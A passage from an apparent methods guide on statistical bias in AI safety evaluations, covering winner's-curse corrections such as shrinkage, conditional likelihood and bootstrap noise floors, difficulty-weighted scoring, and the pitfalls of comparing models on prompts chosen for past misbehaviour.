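Such formulas give erratic estimates when there are few cases. Robbins's formula predicts 6.00 claims for customers who made five, but 1.75 for those who made six, because only four customers fall into each group. A smooth curve fitted to all the counts gives 1.34 and 1.57. An evaluator would have the same problem with prompts that nearly always cause misbehaviour. If a run had two prompts with eight bad rollouts out of ten and none with nine, the estimated misbehaviour rate for a prompt with eight bad rollouts out of nine would be 0%. If the run also had two prompts with nine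 bad rollouts out of ten, the estimate would be 82%.

*Empirical Bayes* also describes a compromise, fitting a more flexible curve than a beta. Its example uses 844 cancer operations. In each, surgeons removed between 1 and 69 lymph nodes and counted the malignant ones. About 38% of patients had an observed rate below 1%, but the fitted curve put only 12% of true rates below 1%. A patient with three malignant nodes out of six had an expected true rate of 44.6%. The method allows a different number of nodes for each patient, so it would also suit a pool whose prompts had different numbers of rollouts.

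The whole pool's counts can also correct a claim about how many prompts are safe. The naturalist Alexander Corbet, who had trapped butterflies in Malaya for two years, asked how many new species another year would bring, and the statistician R. A. Fisher answered by assuming that the rates at which species turned up followed a particular curve. In 1956 Good and Toulmin published a formula that avoids this assumption and uses only y(k), the number of species seen exactly k times. For a second period as long as the first, their estimate of the number of new species is y(1) − y(2) + y(3) − y(4) + …. In the running pool, the formula predicts that 133 of the 547 prompts with no bad rollouts would produce at least one in ten more rollouts. The correct figure is 128, and the small gap arises because the number of rollouts has an upper limit.

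For filters based on the total effect of a change, Efron's *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011) examines a formula for estimates with bell-shaped errors. If a prompt's observed effect is d and its standard error is s, then

expected true effect = d + s² × (slope of ln f at d),

where f is the density of the observed effects over all prompts. At the high end f is falling, so the slope is negative and the estimate comes down. Suppose the observed effects follow a bell curve with an average of 5 points and a standard deviation of 15, and each has a standard error of 9. An observed effect of 35 points then shrinks to 24.2.

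The formula suits effects measured with hundreds of rollouts per arm. With ten per arm, measured effects can only be multiples of 10 percentage points, so there is no smooth density whose slope can be estimated. The largest effects are also the hardest to correct, because few prompts have them and the slope estimate there is uncertain.

### Correcting each prompt for having passed

Another approach treats each kept prompt separately and allows for the fact that it passed the filter. For a prompt with k bad rollouts and cut-offs of 20% and 80%, the evaluator finds the true rate p that maximises

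(probability of k bad rollouts at p)/(probability of two to eight bad rollouts at p).

This is a conditional likelihood. Zhong and Prentice (2008) developed a version for genome-wide association studies in *Bias-reduced estimators and confidence intervals for odds ratios in genome-wide association studies*. These studies test hundreds of thousands of genetic variants for a link with a disease and report those that pass a strict threshold, so the reported links tend to look stronger than they are.

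The next table shows the results of applying the method to the running pool. The typical error in the last row is the root-mean-square difference between a prompt's estimated rate and its true rate.

| Bad rollouts out of 10 | Observed rate | Conditional likelihood | Shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 0% | 16.7% |
| 3 | 30% | 24.0% | 23.3% |
| 4 | 40% | 38.2% | 30.0% |
| 5 | 50% | 50.0% | 36.7% |
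| 6 | 60% | 61.8% | 43.3% |
| 7 | 70% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| 8 | 80% | 100% | 56.7% |
| Average over kept prompts | 31.5% | 21.4% | 24.4% |
| Typical error for one prompt | 13.5 points | 17.5 points | 10.5 points |

The conditional estimate for a prompt with two bad rollouts is 0% because, when p is tiny, nearly every prompt that passes has exactly two. For a single prompt, this estimate is worse than no correction. It doesn't use data from the rest of the pool, so it can't reflect that prompts with a true rate of 50% are rare.

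Geneticists have had a similar experience. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* (Forde, Hemani and Ferguson, 2023) compared corrections on simulated data and on real data for body mass index, type 2 diabetes and height. The widely used conditional-likelihood methods tended to perform poorly, while the others, including empirical Bayes and a bootstrap, gave results closer to one another. According to the review, Zhong and Prentice's best estimator was a weighted one with almost no bias except in studies with very little power. But in studies with low to moderate power, Zhong and Prentice's estimators tended to vary more than the uncorrected figure.

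For an effect that is z standard errors from zero and passes if z is beyond ±c, the genetics version maximises

φ(z − μ)/[Φ(μ − c) + Φ(−μ − c)],

where μ is now the true effect in standard errors, φ is the bell curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a point. With c at 1.96, an observed effect of 2.0 standard errors falls to about 0.5, while 3.0 falls to 2.5 and 4.0 to 3.9. An effect that only just passed loses most of its size.

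The method is more useful for a whole set of prompts when the rejected counts are lost but the cut-offs are known. The evaluator fits a beta distribution to the kept counts, dividing each count's probability by the probability of passing, and then shrinks the rates as before. With 250 kept prompts, the evaluator can't tell a Beta(1, 6) pool, with an average rate of 14%, from a Beta(0.1, 3.2) pool, with an average of 3%. But the two pools give nearly the same corrected rate for the kept prompts, 24.4% and 24.5%. If the pool is roughly beta-shaped, losing the rejected counts therefore affects the estimate of the pool's rate much more than the estimate for the kept prompts.

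### Subtracting what luck alone would produce

Some results have no simple shrinkage formula. One is the average loss on the 10% of questions where irrelevant text reduces a model's accuracy most. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang correct it with a bootstrap, which means drawing repeatedly from data already collected:

1. Take each question's 20 runs without the irrelevant text.
2. Draw 20 results from them at random, with replacement, to stand in for the runs without the text. Draw another 20 from the same runs to stand in for those with it.
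3. Calculate the apparent change on every question, pick the worst 10% and average the loss.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times. The average is the noise floor, which they subtract from the observed loss.

The same procedure works for the average absolute change per question. This average is above zero even when the text has no effect, because random changes in either direction count as positive. For GPT-5.5 on Humanity's Last Exam, the observed average was 4.2 points and the noise floor was 2.8, which leaves 1.4 points.

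Zhang, Koyejo and Yang warn that the result is not an unbiased estimate of the text's effect. For example, suppose the true changes and the luck both follow bell curves with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points. The worst tenth of questions would show an average loss of 24.8 points. Subtracting the noise floor of 17.5 would leave 7.3, but the true loss on those questions would average 12.4. The subtraction is right only if the text has no effect on any question.

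Resampling from a small number of runs causes an error in the other direction, because it understates the variance. A question that the model answered correctly 20 times out of 20 shows no variation when resampled, even if its true success rate is 97%. On average, the variance is 5% too low with 20 runs and 20% too low with five. A noise floor is therefore better for checking whether a result is larger than chance would produce than for estimating the result's size.

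### Which correction wins depends on the aim

*Valuing Winners* compares five families of methods for experiments that pick the best treatment: sample splitting, resampling methods such as the bootstrap, conditional inference, empirical Bayes, and empirical likelihood, which builds a confidence interval without assuming a bell curve. The main simulation had two treatments and 20 to 100 people in total, with each setting repeated 20,000 times. The gap between the treatments ranged from zero to one standard deviation of individual outcomes.

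The study separates three aims that people often confuse: estimating how good the chosen treatment is, estimating how good the truly best treatment is, and deciding which treatment to use. The table lists the recommended method for each aim, based on average bias for the first two.

| Gap between treatments, in standard deviations | Value of the chosen treatment | Value of the best treatment | Choosing the treatment |
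|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cross-fitting | Cross-fitting | Doesn't matter |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | Cross-fitting | Bootstrap | No correction |
| 0.8 | No correction | No correction | No correction |

With 100 people and a gap of 0.2, an experimenter who uses all the data to choose a treatment picks the worse one 16% of the time. Holding out half the data raises this to 24%.

The ranking changes again for mean squared error, which counts both bias and noise. When the treatments are equal, the study recommends empirical Bayes in its summary table but the bootstrap in its text. Another simulation, based on a commercial testing platform, used 5,700 visitors and two to ten versions of a web page. Empirical Bayes had the lowest mean squared error with few versions, but the bootstrap did better than it as the number of versions grew.

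Shrinkage should work better for an evaluator with 1,000 prompts than it does here with two treatments. The method relies on an estimate of how much the candidates differ, and with two treatments that estimate comes from only two numbers. *Valuing Winners* points out that the method works best with many candidates.

### Prompt search is a different problem

Developers often search for the instruction wording that gives a model its highest score, then report that score. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, studied this practice with 11 open-weight models, maths and law questions, two search methods and four search budgets. Their correction, SIREN, starts from a fixed shortlist of instructions. It splits the questions in half ten times, each time using one half to weight the instructions and the other to score them, then averages the results.

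Depending on the subject and search method, the winner's score on the questions used to choose it averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above a reference score calculated from many more splits. SIREN's averages were between 0.2 points below the reference and 0.1 above it.

Those gaps overstate the winner's curse, because the reference uses SIREN's own weighting. At the setting Zhang, Zhou and colleagues used, an instruction with 40% accuracy gets only about 1.1 times the weight of one with 30%. The reference is therefore close to the shortlist's average, so the gaps include the best instruction's real advantage over the average one. The researchers acknowledge that the gaps can include such differences between reporting rules. They also tested a method that picks a single winner on half the questions and scores it on the other half. Its scores were 0.7 to 0.9 points below the uncorrected ones, which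 is a better guide to the size of the curse.

The difference can change a decision. With one search budget, Yi-1.5 scored 19.6% on maths with its default instruction. The winning instruction scored 21.4% on the questions used to choose it and 21.1% in the held-out version, while SIREN gave 19.3%. By SIREN's figure, the search lowered the score, but a developer who deploys only the winning instruction should expect an improvement.

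When a developer chooses one instruction from a shortlist, each instruction's score is uncertain because it was tried on a limited number of questions, so using more questions reduces the bias. When the developer filters test prompts, the uncertainty in each observed rate comes from the limited number of rollouts per prompt, and adding more prompts to the pool leaves the bias unchanged. A large pool does show how the true rates are distributed, which makes shrinkage possible, whereas a shortlist of a few instructions gives much less information about how their true scores are distributed.

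### When the corrections fail

With one rollout per prompt, no method can separate luck from real differences. A pool where every prompt has a true rate of 10% produces the same counts as one where a tenth of the prompts always cause misbehaviour and the rest never do. Two rollouts per prompt give a poor estimate of the surviving fraction, which would be 0.29, give or take 0.06, in a pool of 1,000 like the running example. The evaluator also learns only the mean and variance of the true rates from two rollouts, so can't check whether a beta distribution fits.

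Shrinkage can make the estimate worse when the prompts' true rates form two separate clusters. In the earlier pool, half the prompts never cause misbehaviour and the rest do so half the time. Only the second group can pass the "2 to 8" filter, and its observed rate of 50% is correct, but the five steps would fit a Beta(0.5, 1.5) distribution and lower the rate to 45.8%. To catch this, the evaluator should compare the observed counts of bad rollouts with those the fitted distribution predicts. In this pool, it predicts that 160 prompts in 1,000 would have exactly one bad rollout, but only about five would.

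For such a pool, the evaluator can fit a mixture. *Bayesian Methods to Overcome the Winner's Curse in Genetic Studies* (Xu, Craiu and Sun, 2011) uses a spike-and-slab distribution, which puts some of the probability at or near zero and spreads the rest over larger effects.

Shrinkage doesn't require knowing the cut-offs, as long as the evaluator selected on the counts alone and kept the whole pool's data. Conditional likelihood does, because its estimates depend on them. For example, a prompt with three bad rollouts gets an estimate of 24% if the lower cut-off was two, and 0% if it was three. A noise floor also requires knowing the selection rule, since the simulation has to repeat it. If the evaluator read the transcripts and kept the prompts that looked most worrying, none of these formulas describes the selection, because of two prompts with three bad rollouts each, the one that looked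 worse may well have the higher true rate.

### When to pay for new rollouts

The evaluator should calculate both the observed and the shrunk rate. If they lead to the same decision, the shrunk rate is good enough to report. But suppose a company will release a model only if its rate on the kept prompts is below 30%. In the running example, the model would fail at the observed rate of 31.5% and pass at the shrunk rate of 24.4%. The decision then depends on the correction, so new rollouts are worth running.

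New rollouts needn't cost much. One on each of the 250 kept prompts would cost about $815 at the median of $3.26 per task that Ndzomga reports for coding agents. The resulting average would have a standard error of about 2.6 points, small enough to distinguish 24.4% from 31.5%. Ten per prompt would reduce the standard error to 0.8 points.

New rollouts are also the right choice if each prompt had only one or two rollouts, if the fitted distribution predicts the counts badly, or if someone selected the prompts by judgement. The same goes for any claim about a specific prompt, because the typical error is 10.5 points even after shrinkage.

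If new rollouts are impossible, the correction to use depends on which data is still available. Evaluators who have the whole pool's counts should use shrinkage. Those who have only the kept prompts' counts and the cut-offs should fit the beta distribution that accounts for those prompts having passed the filter, and describe the result as provisional. For a worst-tenth figure, evaluators should split the stored runs if possible and use the noise floor only as a check.

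An evaluator who collects new rollouts can still use the old ones. Bowden and Dudbridge (2009), in *Unbiased estimation of odds ratios*, point out that data selected for being extreme can't give an unbiased estimate by themselves. Combining them with new data can, and the estimate is more precise than one from the new data alone. *Correcting for bias in the selection and validation of informative diagnostic tests* derives a version for counts. Suppose a prompt had three bad rollouts in the ten used for selection and one in ten new ones. Simple pooling gives 4/20, or 20%, which is biased upwards. The corrected method considers every way of assigning the 20 rollouts to two batches of ten that would still have led to the prompt being selected, and averages the new batch's rate over them. With cut-offs of 20% and 80%, the selection batch could have had two, three or all four of the bad rollouts,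 and the estimate is 15.3%.

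## Reweighting prompts to a fixed difficulty mix

An evaluator can keep every prompt and change how much each one counts. The arithmetic is simple, but a careless version gives every model nearly the same score.

### The procedure and its uses

1. Sort the prompts into bins by observed rate, such as low, middle and high.
2. Choose the difficulty mix (each bin's share of the final score), and keep it the same from one evaluation to the next.
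3. Measure the misbehaviour rate in each bin.
4. Multiply each bin's rate by its share and add up the results.

With three bins, shares s₁, s₂ and s₃ and rates r₁, r₂ and r₃, the score is

s₁ × r₁ + s₂ × r₂ + s₃ × r₃.

A fixed mix can keep a test comparable when its prompts change. Suppose an evaluator adds 1,000 prompts to the running pool, all similar to those in its lowest bin, where the model misbehaves 6.6% of the time. The plain average falls from 10% to 8.3%, although the model hasn't changed. The fixed-mix score stays the same because the lowest bin keeps the same weight. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a test of attacks that try to get around a model's safety training, lists prompt construction among the differences that make attack success rates hard to compare across benchmarks. It also lists the types of harm, the choice of attacks, the graders and the scoring rules,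 which a fixed difficulty mix doesn't correct for.

Fixed shares also keep easy prompts from dominating the average. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) examined results from 77 models on 1,000 hostile dialogues and found that 67 of the models responded safely more than 95% of the time. Averages this close together give little information about the few prompts on which the models differ.

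No difficulty mix is neutral, including the plain average over the running pool, in which the low bin described below supplies 86% of the score. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, make a similar point about averaging eight safety benchmarks. Equal weights count a behaviour several times if several benchmarks measure it, so any combined score depends on a choice about what matters.

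### Equal shares in the running pool

Suppose the evaluator sorts the 1,000 prompts into bins of 0 to 2, 3 to 6 and 7 to 10 bad rollouts, and gives each bin a third of the score. The weights in the table are scaled to average 1.

| Bad rollouts out of 10 | Prompts | Weight per prompt | Rate on selection rollouts | Rate on new rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 858 | 0.39 | 4.9% | 6.6% |
| 3 to 6 | 133 | 2.5 | 38.5% | 29.0% |
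| 7 to 10 | 9 | 37 | 75.1% | 53.4% |
| Score with equal shares | | | 39.5% | 29.7% |

Regression to the mean lowers the score by about 10 points on new rollouts. In the plain average, a small rise on 858 prompts cancels the large falls on the other 142. Weighting the bins equally prevents this cancellation, because a third of the score then comes from the nine prompts with the most bad rollouts, whose observed rates were inflated most by chance. The evaluator should therefore estimate the bin rates from held-out rollouts.

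### When the shares decide the score

Sorting prompts by the tested model's own misbehaviour rates creates a deeper problem that held-out rollouts don't solve. If the same rollouts are used to sort the prompts and to measure each bin's rate, the low bin's rate must be between 0% and 20%, the middle bin's between 30% and 60%, and the high bin's between 70% and 100%. With equal shares, any model with at least one prompt in each bin must then score between 33.3% and 60%.

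In practice the scores are much closer together than that. The next table compares three models. The middle row is the model from the running example. The true rates of the other two follow Beta distributions with different averages, Beta(0.25, 4.75) and Beta(1, 4). The prompts are sorted separately for each model, using that model's rollouts.

| Model's average over the pool | Prompts in the high bin | Score on selection rollouts | Score on held-out rollouts |
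|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | 38.4% | 27.3% |
| 10% | 9 | 39.5% | 29.7% |
| 20% | 35 | 41.5% | 34.3% |

The worst model misbehaves four times as often as the best, but their scores differ by only 3 points on the selection rollouts and by 7 on held-out rollouts. A worse model has more prompts in the high bin, but each bin's share of the score is fixed, which cancels most of the difference. The number of prompts in each bin is more informative here than the score.

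The bins should instead come from a reference, such as an earlier model, a panel of other models or human ratings. Suppose the model from the running example is the reference, and a new model misbehaves half as often on every prompt. The prompts stay in their bins, every bin's rate halves, and the score falls from 29.7% to 14.8%. If the bins came from the new model's own misbehaviour rates, the high bin would be empty about four times in five, in which case there would be no score to report.

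All of the new model's rollouts count as held-out, because none of them were used to sort the prompts. Only the reference model needs fresh rollouts for its score.

### How published evaluations set difficulty

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, test whether models behave differently when a prompt is presented as part of a safety evaluation. Their full design has 480 prompts of four types, with each type balanced across three levels of difficulty. They rank the prompts by how often a single reference model refuses them in a neutral wording, then divide the ranking into thirds to set the levels. So far they have run a 20-prompt pilot. The pilot's reference model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, is also one of the models under test, and they plan to repeat the sorting with other reference models to check that the levels aren't specific to one.

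Splitting the ranked prompts into thirds keeps the bins the same size, so no prompt needs a large weight. But what counts as "hard" then changes whenever the pool does. Ties can also make the levels arbitrary. In the running pool, 547 prompts have no bad rollouts, enough to fill the lowest third and most of the middle one. Burnat and Davidson measure refusals at temperature zero. If each prompt has two wordings and each wording gets one answer, the refusal rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so many prompts would tie.

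Scoring prompts on a panel of models makes the selection less dependent on the quirks of one model. *SoK* (2025), which compares attacks on language models and defences against them, scored 300 harmful requests on 29 models. It kept the 50 requests with the highest average rate of harmful answers and the 50 with the lowest. This suits its purpose, because a defence can only show a benefit on requests where models misbehave, and an attack can only show an effect on requests where they don't. However, the average over all 100 requests means little by itself, because it depends on the choice to take equal numbers from the two extremes and none from the middle.

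The choice of prompts can make a large difference to the measured misbehaviour rate. In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) generated a large pool of attack prompts and used four small open models to pick the 500 that worked on the most models. On ten other models, the chosen prompts succeeded 81.8% of the time, compared with 53.1% for 500 random prompts from the same pool.

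A panel might also be unfair to models from the same families as its members. To check this, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues reselected the prompts without the Llama models on their panel, then did the same for the Gemma model. The success rates on four models from those families changed by at most 1.6 points. That is reassuring, although the rate for one well-defended Llama model fell by a fifth, from 7.0% to 5.6%.

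*RefusalBench* (2026) sets its levels without using model results. Its 141 biology prompts form 47 sets of three, and the prompts in each set differ only in the biological target, which is harmless, borderline or potentially dangerous. The researchers froze the prompts before running any model, so random variation in a model's responses could not affect the levels. But the levels rank how dangerous a request is, which may not match how often models misbehave on it.

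Evaluators also use difficulty to divide prompts into comparable sets. *The Safety Operator* (2026) started with 300 pairs of harmful and harmless requests and divided them into sets for training, evaluation and final testing. When the researchers split the pairs at random, the sets differed by up to 5.2 points in the rate of harmful answers and 8.0 points in the rate of needless refusals. They then sorted the prompts into three levels by measured rate (zero, above zero but below 50%, and 50% or more) and balanced the levels across the sets. The gap between the evaluation and test sets fell to 0.0 points on both measures. The researchers calculated this gap from the same measurements they had used to make the split, so new rollouts would probably show a small gap again.

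Balancing by difficulty doesn't always improve a test. Spagliardi and colleagues looked for small subsets of prompts that would rank models in the same order as a full benchmark. They estimated each prompt's difficulty from a panel, and one of their methods sorted the prompts by difficulty into four equal groups and picked from each in turn. They compared this method with an otherwise identical one without the groups, using ten models not used to choose the prompts.

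On SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions, a balanced subset of 68 questions had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the full ranking, compared with 0.68 for an unbalanced subset. Random selection needed about 556 questions to reach a correlation of 0.90 on this benchmark, fewer than any other method. On SimpleSafety, balancing lowered the correlation for 20 prompts from 0.90 to 0.84. On the other four benchmarks, the correlations for balanced and unbalanced subsets were within 0.04 of each other.

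Item response theory can also adjust for prompt difficulty, without sorting prompts into bins. It estimates a difficulty for each prompt and an overall safety level for each model, and the safety estimates share a scale even when the models answer different prompts. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted item response curves to the answers of 192 models.

Their method also estimates how sharply each prompt separates safe models from unsafe ones, but picking the sharpest prompts leads to a winner's curse. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues picked the 25 sharpest prompts using half the models, then estimated their sharpness again on the other half. The prompts kept only 28% of their sharpness on one benchmark and 38% on another. A form of shrinkage, which uses prior assumptions to make extreme estimates less extreme, raised those figures to 68% and 76%.

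### How a reference ages

A prompt's difficulty depends on the models used to estimate it. Spagliardi and colleagues warn that their difficulty estimates apply only to the group of models that produced them. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* makes the same point about training, where a problem's success rate depends on both the problem and the current model, so using outdated estimates means allocating rollouts to the wrong problems. A training system can update its estimates as it goes, but if an evaluator does so, new scores are no longer on the same scale as those of earlier models.

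As models get safer, the rates in all the bins may fall towards zero, which leaves the score little room to fall further. New models may also fail on different prompts from the reference. If a new model averaged 10% over the running pool but its rates were unrelated to the reference's, every bin would have a true average of about 10%. The score would then be about 10% whatever the shares, and unequal weights would only add noise. The evaluator can check whether the new model's rates still climb clearly from the low bin to the high one. If they don't, the reference's rates no longer indicate which prompts the new model is likely to fail on.

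When adopting a new reference, the evaluator should score at least one model with both the old and new bins. If that model gets 8% with the old bins and 20% with the new ones, the 12-point difference comes from the bins. Without this overlap, a reader could mistake the difference for a change in the models' behaviour.

Model rankings may change less than rates do when the prompts change. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues rebuilt their benchmark without any of the original prompts, and the rank correlation they report implies that only 4 of the 45 pairs of models changed order. But the same panel chose both sets of prompts, so this doesn't test what happens when the panel is out of date.

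### The cost in precision

Unequal weights make a score noisier, because it depends on fewer prompts. The statistician Leslie Kish proposed a simple measure of the loss, the effective sample size. It is the number of equally weighted prompts that would give the same precision:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)²/(sum of the squared weights).

For bins with shares s₁, s₂ and s₃ that contain N₁, N₂ and N₃ prompts, this becomes

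1/(s₁²/N₁ + s₂²/N₂ + s₃²/N₃).

With equal shares in the running pool, the sum in brackets is (1/858 + 1/133 + 1/9)/9, or about 0.0133, so the effective sample size is about 75. The nine prompts in the high bin account for 93% of that sum.

The next table compares several mixes. The last column gives the standard error with ten new rollouts on every prompt.

| Shares of the low, middle and high bins | Effective sample size | Score on new rollouts | Standard error |
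|---|---|---|---|
| 86%, 13%, 1% (plain average) | 1,000 | 10.0% | 0.5 points |
| 70%, 25%, 5% | 760 | 14.5% | 0.6 points |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 450 | 18.0% | 0.9 points |
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 190 | 22.7% | 1.4 points |
| Equal shares | 75 | 29.7% | 2.3 points |
| Equal shares, weights capped at 10 | 310 | 22.1% | 1.1 points |

Kish's formula underestimates the precision lost by weighting the bins to equal shares. It implies a standard error of about 1.7 points, but the actual figure is about 2.3. Little and Vartivarian, in *Does Weighting for Nonresponse Increase the Variance of Survey Means?*, explain that the formula assumes roughly constant variance and is a good approximation when the grouping variable is only weakly related to the outcome. Difficulty bins violate both conditions. The prompts in the high bin have the largest weights and also vary much more than the low-rate prompts, so the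 score is only as precise as a plain average over about 42 prompts.

Survey statisticians often cap very large weights. Potter and Zheng's *Methods and Issues in Trimming Extreme Weights in Sample Surveys* notes that such weights can make a survey's results excessively variable. The US national school assessment also caps them. NCES's *School and Student Weight Trimming Adjustments for the 2014 Assessment* explains that capping introduces some bias in exchange for a presumably larger reduction in variance.

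Capping the prompt weights has the same effect as choosing a different difficulty mix. Limiting each weight to ten times the average cuts the high bin's share from 33% to 12%, leaves the other two bins with 44% each, and lowers the score from 29.7% to 22.1%. An evaluator who finds the original mix too noisy should instead choose shares that need less extreme weights and report them, so that readers know what the score represents.

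The evaluator can also raise the effective sample size, to about 490, by combining the middle and high bins and giving half the score to each of the two bins that remain. The alternative is to find more high-rate prompts, but getting 100 of them would mean screening about 11,000 candidates like those in the running pool, which would take about 110,000 selection rollouts.

### Weighting back to the pool

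Weights can also recover the average of the original pool after selection, if every prompt had a known, non-zero chance of being selected. The evaluator weights each prompt by one divided by that chance, so a prompt with a one-in-ten chance stands for ten prompts. Spencer (2000), in *An Approximate Design Effect for Unequal Weighting*, describes this as common practice in surveys, because omitting the weights causes bias when the weights are correlated with the quantity of interest.

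An ordinary filter fails this condition. The "2 to 8" filter gives 750 prompts in the running pool no chance of staying, and no weight can make up for having no data on them. This doesn't matter for the model whose rollouts were used to sort the prompts, since those rollouts cover the whole pool. But if the evaluator tests the next model only on the 250 kept prompts, the results give no information about its misbehaviour rate on the other 750.

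The remedy is to keep a random share of the rejected prompts. Suppose the evaluator keeps a tenth of them, or 75, and gives each a weight of 10. For a model that behaves like the original one, new rollouts would give an average of 24.4% on the 250 prompts and 5.2% on the 75. The plain average over all 325 prompts would be 19.9%, which describes neither group nor the pool. The weighted average is

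(250 × 24.4% + 750 × 5.2%)/1,000 = 10.0%,

which is the right answer for the pool.

With ten new rollouts per prompt, this estimate has a standard error of about 0.9 points. Kish's formula gives an effective sample size of 129, which understates the estimate's precision. It is as precise as an estimate from about 270 random prompts, because the large weights belong to low-rate prompts, whose results vary little.

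A plain random sample of 325 prompts would be slightly more precise, with a standard error of about 0.8 points. An evaluator who wants only the pool's average should therefore take a random sample. Keeping a tenth of the rejected prompts makes sense when the main test requires the 250 prompts anyway, since estimating the pool's average then takes only another 750 rollouts.

The retained share shouldn't be too small. If the evaluator kept 1% of the rejected prompts, only seven or eight would remain, each with a weight of 100. One more bad rollout on any of them would raise the estimate for the whole pool by a percentage point.

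Many safety prompts have an unknown probability of selection. OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", for example, come from real conversations in which an earlier model misbehaved, with no record of how likely each was to be selected from ordinary traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* compares how well these prompts and a uniform random sample of conversations predict whether each kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common after a release. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the random sample predicted the direction correctly 12 times and the Challenging Prompts 7 times, about what chance would give.

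## Comparing models on prompts chosen for past misbehaviour

Evaluators often save the prompts on which an older model misbehaved and run newer models on them. The newer models usually do better, but some of that improvement would appear even if nobody had changed the model.

### An identical-model test

Suppose an evaluator runs a model once on each of the running pool's 1,000 prompts. The model misbehaves on about 100 of them, and the evaluator saves those prompts to test the next version. Someone then runs the test on the same model by mistake, with the same settings, and it misbehaves on about 25 of the 100 prompts. Misbehaviour on these prompts seems to have fallen by about 75%, since the model misbehaved on all of them the first time.

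The 25% is (0.5 + 1)/(5 + 1), the expected true misbehaviour rate of a prompt whose only rollout was bad. The test no longer includes the other 900 prompts, which would produce about 75 bad rollouts if run again.

For any pool, the rerun rate of prompts saved after a single bad rollout is

μ + σ²/μ,

where μ is the mean of the true rates and σ² is their variance. In the running pool this is 0.10 + 0.015/0.10, or 25%. If every prompt had a true rate of 10%, the rerun rate would be 10%, and the identical model would seem to have improved by 90%. If a tenth of the prompts always caused misbehaviour and the rest never did, the rerun rate would be 100%.

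The saved failures look the same in all three pools, so the evaluator has to run the old model again to find out how much its misbehaviour rate would fall without any change to the model. One new rollout on each of the 100 prompts estimates the old model's rate with a standard error of about 4 points. If a new model then misbehaves on 20% of the prompts, that should be compared with the old model's 25% on the rerun rather than its original 100%, so the improvement is a fifth instead of four fifths.

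Many test sets start as lists of individual failures. People hired to attack a model save the attacks that worked, and companies save the conversations that users complained about. These records rarely include how often similar prompts caused no trouble.

### When a safety fix looks better than it is

The same error makes a safety fix look more effective than it is if the evaluator tests it only on prompts with high observed rates. As shown earlier, the misbehaviour rate on the running pool's 41 or so prompts with five or more bad rollouts out of ten falls from 58.2% to 42.2% when the unfixed model runs again. The table shows three possible "fixes", each tested on new rollouts.

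| What the fix does to every true rate | Rate with the fix | Change from the original 58.2% | Change from the rerun 42.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.2% | down 28% | none |
| Cuts it by a quarter | 31.6% | down 46% | down 25% |
| Raises it by a fifth | 50.6% | down 13% | up 20% |

In the last row, a change that makes the model worse looks like an improvement. With the 100 prompts saved after a single failure, no change could look harmful, because the old model's recorded score is already 100%.

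Running the unfixed model again removes the error, because both models are then compared using new rollouts on the same prompts. Ten rollouts on each of the 41 prompts means 410 rollouts per model. The difference between the two models' misbehaviour rates then has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a cut of a quarter.

Even an accurate result on these prompts is weak evidence about the whole pool. The 41 prompts account for only about 17% of the pool's misbehaviour, so a fix that eliminated misbehaviour on all of them and did nothing elsewhere would lower the pool's rate from 10% to 8.3%. If the developers read those prompts while designing the fix, they also need to test it on similar prompts they haven't seen, because new rollouts on the old prompts can't show whether the fix works on others.

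A real example is OpenAI's October 2025 update to GPT-5, which was meant to improve its replies to people in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* reports a test on more than 1,000 challenging conversations about mental health. The updated model followed the company's guidelines in 92% of them, compared with 27% for the previous version. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that compliance also rose from 77% to 91% in conversations about suicide and from 50% to 97% in those about emotional dependence on the chatbot.

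These figures correspond to reductions of 89%, 61% and 94% in undesired responses. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives a range of 65–80% for the update's overall effect. OpenAI says it built the mental health and emotional dependence tests around cases its existing models handled badly.

Chance probably explains little of the rise from 27% to 92%. If the old model's score had come from recordings of its own failures, it would have been 0%. A score of 27% suggests that OpenAI ran the old model again, or that some cases came from other models' failures. The prompts still favour the update, because they focus on situations where there was a lot to improve.

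### OpenAI's Production Benchmarks

GPT-5.5's harassment score, mentioned in the first section, comes from OpenAI's Production Benchmarks. OpenAI built them from real traffic because its models were scoring near the maximum on older tests. According to the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI chose cases where existing models were "not yet giving ideal responses". The company warns there, as it does for GPT-5.5, that the error rates don't represent average traffic.

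GPT-5.4 broke the harassment policy in 21% of the benchmark's harassment cases. The card's forecast for ordinary traffic was about 47 violations per 100,000 outputs, and OpenAI measured about 63 per 100,000 after release. The forecast was too low, but it was far closer to the measured rate than the benchmark score was.

The scores can still be useful for comparing models. The benchmark already existed in October 2025, before GPT-5.1 came out, so unless OpenAI has since added newer cases, GPT-5.1 and its successors are all tested on prompts chosen from the failures of older models. GPT-5.1 has the lowest score of four models in seven of the nine categories in the GPT-5.5 card, which could well reflect real progress since GPT-5.1.

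A set of prompts chosen for past misbehaviour can overrepresent one kind of request. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on hate, down from 0.943 for GPT-5.4. OpenAI found that the lower score came from requests to translate text containing disallowed content. These requests don't violate its policies.

The same card describes a test of factual errors based on conversations that users of earlier models had flagged. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims per response. If many of the flags came from GPT-5.4 users, the test was harder for GPT-5.4 than for a model that makes different mistakes.

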